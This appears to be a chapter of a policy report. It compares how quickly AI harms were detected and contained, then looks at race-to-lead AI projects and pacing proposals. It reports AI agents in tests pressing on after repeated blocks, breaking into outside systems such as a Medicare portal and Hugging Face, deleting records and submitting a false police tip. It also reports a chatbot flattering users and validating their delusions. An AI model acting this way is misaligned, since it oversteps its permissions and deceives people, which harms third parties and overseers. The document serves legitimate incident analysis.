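On Friday 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Complaints spread quickly, and VentureBeat (2025) describes reports that the model supported users' delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had it back by Tuesday and that paying users were due to follow that day. OpenAI took about two days to recognise the problem and two more to withdraw the update.

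The harm from OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update, which the company rolled back after four days, was easier to contain than most. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so many people could notice a change in the model's behaviour. Every conversation ran on the company's own computers, and it still had the earlier version. OpenAI also had a chance to avoid the harm altogether. Some of its expert testers had felt before the launch that the model seemed slightly off, but the company gave more weight to good test scores and favourable reactions from a small group of users. Nobody knows what people did on the model's advice in those four days, and the rollback could not reverse it.

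xAI took longer to act over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, although the harm was in plain sight. In late December 2025 large numbers of users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later X announced that it had blocked edits putting real people in revealing clothing, for subscribers too. Reuters reporters could still get sexualised images from Grok in early February.

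The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not distinguish altered photographs of real people from other sexualised images, so the number of victims is uncertain. At that average rate, each day of delay added more than 270,000 images. Detecting the problem faster would hardly have helped, because victims and journalists were complaining within days. xAI could have turned the feature off while working on a fix, but did not. X can delete the images from its site but not the copies people have saved.

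Anthropic found a third kind of harm by monitoring how customers used its model Claude. In mid-September 2025 it noticed suspicious activity (Fortune, 2025) and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company spent about ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and alerting affected organisations. The attackers had already broken into a few targets, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

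Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing only because Claude is a closed model. The company has said when it discovered the attack but not when the first intrusion happened, so it is not known how long the attack went undetected. Anthropic said it had thwarted the attack, but closing an account does not retrieve stolen data or stop spies from switching to another company's model.

### Harm before release

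On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the model kept going after repeated blocks and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), because the portal held aggregated statistics and the model saw no individual's medical data.

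Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in parliament:

| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 29 days |
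| Services Australia confirms the flaw | 15 September | 5 days |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of those 88 days. It had wanted to finish its investigation and then send a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), and has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agent broke in between about 4 and 5 in the morning, so even a same-day alert might have come too late to prevent the breach. But during the delay of almost three months, someone with worse intentions could have used the flaw in the portal, and the government had no particular reason to look for it.

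In July, during a test, another OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agent spent five days breaking into outside computers, apparently in search of the test's answers. Faster detection could have shortened the intrusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

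OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day identified three cases in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. The earliest case dated from April. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

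In August, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case of similar severity.

Evidence of these intrusions had been in Anthropic's records for up to seven months. The company found the first three cases within a day of starting to look, so most of the delay came from not looking sooner. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. One company's disclosure can therefore help another detect harm sooner. This benefits the public, but it gives the disclosing company little commercial reason to disclose.

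No employee stepped in to stop any of Anthropic's four intrusions while it was happening. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually continued the attack. SecurityWeek reports that another session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. The quickest response came from PyPI, a public library of Python software, whose automatic security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after one model uploaded it. By then 15 computers had run the package.

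Much smaller harms also went unnoticed. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among several kinds of unintended behaviour, all of which the company judged to have had minimal impact.

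### Why containment cannot start at release

These harms came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own research and testing, so the companies could not limit them by withdrawing a product, and there were no customers to complain. The usual safeguards were also missing, because developers switch them off in many tests to measure everything a model can do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the intrusions it reported in July.

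Liability also works badly at this stage, because an organisation that does not know about a break-in cannot claim compensation for it. In most of these cases, the victims depended on the developer to search its own records and tell them what it found.

Outside testers can catch problems that a developer misses, but their tests can also create risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI itself published an account of the incident and no longer enables internet access by default.

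One contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached outside systems in tests run by the Israeli company Irregular, according to the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), a machine-written summary of news reports.

Many of these failures have simple fixes. Anthropic thinks its four intrusions would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and it reports that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Both companies have also slowed or paused some training and releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A containment plan would need measures like these as soon as a model can act on other computers, which may be months before its release.

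These incidents also count against pre-emption. To reach a dangerous capability first, a developer has to train and test a model before anyone has experience of how such models behave. Any harm that Glasswing prevented should be weighed against the harm developers cause while building and testing such models. The harm from development seems small so far, but a hurried developer has less time to check that its tests are isolated.

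### How the delays compare

| Case | Began | Discovery | How it ended | What could not be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | Users and OpenAI, within about 2 days | OpenAI restored the old version over about 2 days | Decisions made on its advice |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | Victims and journalists, within days | xAI and X restricted the tools on 9 and 14 January | Saved copies and distress |
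| Espionage using Claude | Unknown | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025 | Anthropic closed accounts over about 10 days | Loss of secrets |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | OpenAI, within about 8 weeks | The agent's task ended; the agency secured the portal in September | Exposure of non-public files |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | OpenAI, after about a week, according to unnamed sources | The threat was over before OpenAI noticed | Exposure of internal systems |
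| Intrusions in Anthropic's tests | January 2026 for the earliest | Anthropic, after up to 7 months | The models stopped or the runs ended | Exposure of data; one model also deleted records |
| False police tip | July 2026 | Anthropic, which took about 2 months to detect and report it | The tip ended up as spam | Little |

People discovered the faults in ChatGPT and Grok within days, but developers took from a week to seven months to discover what their unreleased models had done. The released products were probably caught sooner because millions of users could see the problem, while the evidence from tests sat in records that nobody was reading. Harm from a released product could take just as long to discover if it is hard to see. The long delays did little damage, partly because none of the test incidents was still growing when its developer found it.

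Developers also differed in how quickly they told victims. Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after identifying the July cases, while OpenAI waited 29 days to tell Services Australia. Because it moved quickly, Anthropic gave an explanation it later withdrew. In July it attributed the intrusions mainly to operational failures and to models that believed they were in a simulation, but in September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. Even so, a prompt warning followed by a correction is better than a complete account a month later, because a victim can change passwords and repair a flaw without knowing why the model attacked.

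Stopping a system does not necessarily undo what it did, even in trivial cases. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back. The gym could presumably correct the list, so whether a harm is reversible can depend on who controls the affected system.

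### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update because the model ran only on OpenAI's computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time that nobody could have rolled back an open model. The developer of an open model can remove the download, take the model off its own servers and publish a corrected version. But existing copies keep working without any contact with the developer, and their owners can share them or train them into new models under other names.

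American businesses are already building on models of this kind. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) summarises a report on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, published on 20 November 2026 by the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

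The warning about removal concerns companies that would cooperate, but people who misuse a model have no reason to give it up. Suppose 1,000 organisations run a flawed open-weight model and 990 of them switch to a corrected version. If the flaw causes accidents equally often at each organisation, the switch prevents 99% of the accidents. But if the danger comes from five criminal groups among the 1,000, all five can be among the ten that keep the old version, and the switch then prevents none of the harm they cause.

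The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. That would reduce dependence on Chinese developers, but an American company also could not recall a model once people had downloaded it.

Open weights protect users from faulty updates. OpenAI's faulty update reached ChatGPT's users automatically, but a company running its own copy of a model can test a new version and keep the old one if it dislikes the result. This helps with accidents, where the user wants the model to be safe.

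A developer can keep some of the benefits of both approaches by offering a model through its own servers first and publishing the weights later. If a serious problem appeared before then, the developer could still withdraw the model. The wait would have to be longer than the time it is likely to take to detect a problem. Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which would have been long enough to notice a problem as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery, but most of the test incidents took longer to discover.

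### Harms missing from the record

These cases include only harms that someone discovered and made public, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose two harms begin each month, one discovered after a month and the other after a year. Six months in, observers would know only about the first kind and would put the average delay at one month, when it is six and a half. Anthropic's record changed in this way when its August search found an intrusion older than any it had reported in July.

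Companies also decide much of what the public learns. OpenAI did not disclose that its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki earlier in 2026. Outside researchers found about 18,000 posts there from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, according to Infosecurity Magazine. According to Nolan (2026), the company confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and employees said they had known about it for weeks.

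A company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks, so ranking developers by the number of cases in the table would be a mistake. Public databases do not solve this problem. According to the AI Incident Database, for example, the OECD's incident monitor gathers cases automatically from news sources, so it misses incidents that journalists have not heard about.

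The people who judged the damage had reasons to play it down. Anthropic was assessing the effects of its own models' actions, and Marles was reassuring the public about a government website. The Medicare portal held no patient records, which supports the mild assessment in that case, but this was largely luck, since the agent had already tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another Australian agency.

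None of the cases was a catastrophe, so they provide little evidence about how well containment would work in one. People would probably notice a disaster much sooner than a false police tip, but they would have less time to respond, and much of the damage might be permanent by the time they noticed.

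## Projects founded to get there first

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, were both founded to keep less careful developers from controlling AI. The American atomic bomb project similarly began out of fear that Germany would build the weapon first. The histories of these projects show how accurately the founders judged their rivals and what they did once circumstances changed.

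### The atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and in 1939 it stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. That year Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible, in a letter drafted with the physicist Leo Szilard that also mentioned the halt in sales. In 1941 a British report persuaded American officials that a bomb could be ready in time to be used in the war. The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project.

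The fear was reasonable in 1939 but out of date by mid-1942. German officials had concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept only a modest research programme. The Americans learned this more than two years later from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In November 1944 the team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb.

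Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, left in December 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its effort to build a bomb. Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later recalled that some colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. In August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, although Japan had not been the reason for starting the project.

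In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders compares this history with three years of working as a researcher at OpenAI. Saunders argues that anyone who races to stop a rival should write down in advance when to stop, and should keep checking how close the rival is. The Manhattan Project did neither well. Its founders also lost control over the result. Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but it never reached him. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb.

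After the war the United States tried to turn its lead into lasting control. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to run all dangerous nuclear work and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Weeks earlier, the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date. The American project had helped the Soviet one in several ways. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov told Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing research on splitting atoms, which suggested secret weapons work. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked and turned a small Soviet programme into a national priority. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets the design that their first bomb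 closely copied.

The comparison with AI fails in important ways. A bomb needs scarce material and enormous factories, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. AI companies depend on sales and investors and keep facing new rivals, while the Manhattan Project had no customers to lose if it stopped and an enemy that could be defeated. An AI system can also do harm that nobody intended, unlike the bomb, which did its damage when a government chose to use it. Saunders adds that physicists could calculate before the first test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers have no theory that would let them rule out a disaster in this way.

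Unlike the physicists of 1942, AI developers can test their rivals' released products, so an AI company would not need an Alsos mission to discover that a competitor had fallen two years behind. But it cannot see a competitor's unreleased models or know how that competitor would behave if nobody were chasing it.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders feared Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public years later, during a lawsuit between them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI argued, without naming a rival, that because nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive, the world would need a leading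 laboratory that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

At first OpenAI planned to share its lead, encouraging its researchers to publish and promising to share any patents. Its 2018 charter also promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

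This was the kind of stopping condition that the Manhattan Project lacked, but OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI. Saunders calls the clause mostly unrealistic. By September 2026 Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded to make AI safe, was by some accounts ahead in the race, and OpenAI was still competing with it. OpenAI could say that AGI was not yet close or that Anthropic did not qualify, so a rival has little reason to count on the promise.

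OpenAI also came to need more money than donations could supply. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept the power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The board was meant to hold the company to its founding purpose, but it could not do so when employees and investors opposed it.

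Google was as capable as OpenAI's founders had feared. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its competitors, and by 2021 Google had a conversational model called LaMDA. But it was cautious about releasing LaMDA, partly because a chatbot that made things up could damage the company's reputation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview and did not expect it to become so popular. Within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red". The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google "dance".

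This is the clearest case of an acceleration effect in the recent history of AI, since the reaction came within weeks and Google linked it to a greater tolerance for risk in its own plans. A popular product set off the reaction. OpenAI had published research and sold access to similar models for two years without provoking anything comparable. Commercial success may therefore alarm a developer's rivals more than technical progress does.

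### Anthropic and the race to the top

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has long argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever it does, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. It has also argued that some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top". Anthropic would develop safety methods that other companies could adopt, and its good practices would attract talented people, which would put pressure on competitors to match those practices. Amodei says the point is to set an example, and denies that it means hurrying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one. The aim is therefore to influence other companies, but it is closer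 to winning where authoritarian states are concerned. In January 2026 Amodei argued that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, though carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, and in the November essay he still insists that such states must not build AI first.

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Outsiders can check only the results, some of which are consistent with his account. According to TIME's *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic was the first laboratory to commit to safety measures that grow stricter as models become more dangerous, and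 OpenAI and DeepMind later adopted similar policies.

According to Saunders, the first draft of OpenAI's policy did not say whether the company would release a system it knew was at the highest risk level. He and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI then promised to release systems at the top two risk levels only if it could first reduce the risk. Anthropic's example may have helped to raise the subject, but OpenAI's own employees won this promise. The chief executive kept the final say on whether a system was safe enough.

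Amodei says that a leading company can pull others upwards more forcefully, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, but offers no measure of either effect.

### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic first faced this trade-off in the spring of 2022, when it finished training the first version of Claude, more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. It said in March 2023 that it had used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude to customers that month, once the public could use systems nearly as good.

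Google's reaction to ChatGPT suggests that the worry was sound. If a public Claude had been as popular, the rush of early 2023 could have begun half a year sooner. But Anthropic's restraint could delay the rush only until another company released a chatbot, and OpenAI gained the consumer market that Anthropic had declined to open. Holding Claude back may not have delayed the rush at all, since similar technology was available before ChatGPT and had attracted far less attention.

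### The pause commitment and its narrowing

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stronger security and safeguards than the one below. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training if its models became dangerous faster than it could put the required protections in place, and would wait until they were ready. This condition did not depend on what competitors were doing.

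In February 2026, Anthropic made its commitment to delay development depend on its competitors' progress. In its revised policy, quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company promises to delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. The company separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

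Several of the formal models support part of this reasoning. In Gan's simulation, one laboratory's slowdown achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, and in Tan's model it achieves nothing. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when competition is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect developers to take the fewest precautions. In April 2026 OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within about a month. A three-month pause would have left Anthropic about two months behind, so under the revised policy the company could reasonably have decided not to pause. Because the condition depends on what Anthropic believes, outsiders would find it hard to show that the company had broken its promise.

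Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI, told Axios that all the laboratories give in to their incentives. He called Anthropic the most striking example because it had talked most about safety. He also blamed the companies for the race, saying that they had stalled regulation for years instead of pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

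The second charge fits Anthropic less well than the first. It backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to disclose more about safety, and in June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, including technical testing of frontier models. But the laws it had backed by February were about transparency, and none would have required a competitor to observe the pause that Anthropic was then making conditional.

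A dispute in the same weeks showed how little one company's refusal may achieve. Anthropic would not let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, so the US Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI said that it had agreed to supply its own models for use on classified networks. It has voiced many of the same worries as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic's refusal attracted many new customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A race to the top is supposed to reward companies in this way, but the military still obtained a model.

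### The call for pacing

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress.

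Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

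The essay proposes three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
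- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks that pausing in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show how dangerous systems behave. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. This matches Gan's finding that delay helps only if safety knowledge grows in the meantime. The implication for pre-emption is uncomfortable, because on his account researchers could not have used the extra time well until companies had built models capable of deception and cyberattacks. Building those models was therefore partly a way of learning how to make them safe, but it also created the emergency.

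Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all voiced support. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. Here one company's public commitment drew a matching promise from its closest rival within days, which is better evidence for the race to the top than the copied safety policies. But evaluators do not slow a company down, and the limits on speed require everyone to agree.

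Competition law may hinder such an agreement. Felstead explains that an agreement among rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel restricting output, and that even a small chance of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating. Felstead suggests new laws or official guidance to protect genuine safety cooperation. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of measures a company takes alone.

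Agreements between countries would be harder still. Amodei thinks the most achievable would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, followed by shared testing before release. A limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be the most difficult, and he compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. The comparison is weaker on verification, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the training of a model.

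### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to the call to slow it coming from Amodei. Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, with two profitable quarters behind it and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Other critics, whom Fudenberg and Koh cite, warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

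The objection is persuasive because Amodei presents the commercial effect as a benefit. He says a coordinated strategy would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in the lead would naturally prefer a rule that keeps everyone in the same order.

How much a pacing rule protects the leader depends on what it limits. Suppose one company has a capability score of 10 and another has 8. If the rule lets each gain no more than one point a year, the leader can keep its two-point lead for as long as the rule lasts. If the rule instead forbids anyone to go beyond 10 until safety research catches up, the second company can draw level. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium works the second way, so the leader loses its whole lead. Critics could test the leaders' sincerity by asking which kind of rule they would accept.

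A self-interested proposal can also reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a race with fewer firms is slower and safer, so a rule that kept newcomers out might protect both profits and the public. It would also leave more power with a few companies, and someone who distrusts them could reasonably think the added safety isn't worth that.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments. They had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed the deadlines reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI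 labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Commitment | First deadlines |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
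| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The Accord created no new legal requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to slow nobody down. The Chinese developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not sign.

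Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. In November, Amodei proposed that Congress make several of these measures law. His proposal covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI development.

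Anthropic could cite the Accord as a sign of its influence, since the third commitment resembles the step it had taken alone about two weeks earlier. The resemblance is partial, because a visiting auditor sees less than an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop. The summer's intrusions are also a more likely cause. The Accord's wording on hacking followed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a government might have wanted some response to them regardless of which company led the race. If so, failures during development did more to produce common rules than any company's example.

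### What would have happened without these projects

Of the three founding fears, only the fear of a German bomb can be checked with much confidence, because the Allies captured the German scientists and their papers. Germany would not have had a bomb by 1945 even if the United States had never started. The Soviet timeline is much harder to estimate. Without the American example and the stolen design, the Soviet Union would probably have taken longer, but its physicists understood the principle, and Britain might have gone ahead by itself. A later bomb might have meant fewer deaths in 1945 or a worse war afterwards, but historical records cannot be used to determine which.

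Google's files might show what it would have done without ChatGPT. It had a working chatbot and might have released one in 2023 anyway, or waited for years. But even a complete record of its plans would not show how it would have responded to a different challenger, and by 2022 several companies could have built a rival chatbot.

Anthropic's case is the most complicated. Amodei claims that the company can lower the overall risk compared with a world in which it did not exist. In that world, OpenAI would have had one fewer competitor but might have kept the people who left to found Anthropic. They could have made OpenAI more careful, or just faster. Other companies might have written safety policies later, or governments might have stepped in sooner if no company had offered to regulate itself. The answer depends on each of these guesses, and the people who know most about them work for the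 companies involved.

The choice of cases also distorts the picture, because these projects are famous for having reached the front. A laboratory that set out to be a careful leader but ran out of money had little effect, and researchers who decided against starting one left no history to study. Founders also describe their motives with hindsight, as Amodei does in an essay written more than five years after the events. Private messages from the time, such as Altman's email to Musk, are better evidence of what founders believed, but lawsuits have made only some of them public.

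Embedded evaluators could improve the record. A team with access to several companies could see whether a rival's announcement changed a release date or cut short a safety test, much as the Alsos mission could read the German papers. At present, evaluators check safety practices and report incidents, and they would need the companies' consent to publish anything about the companies' plans.
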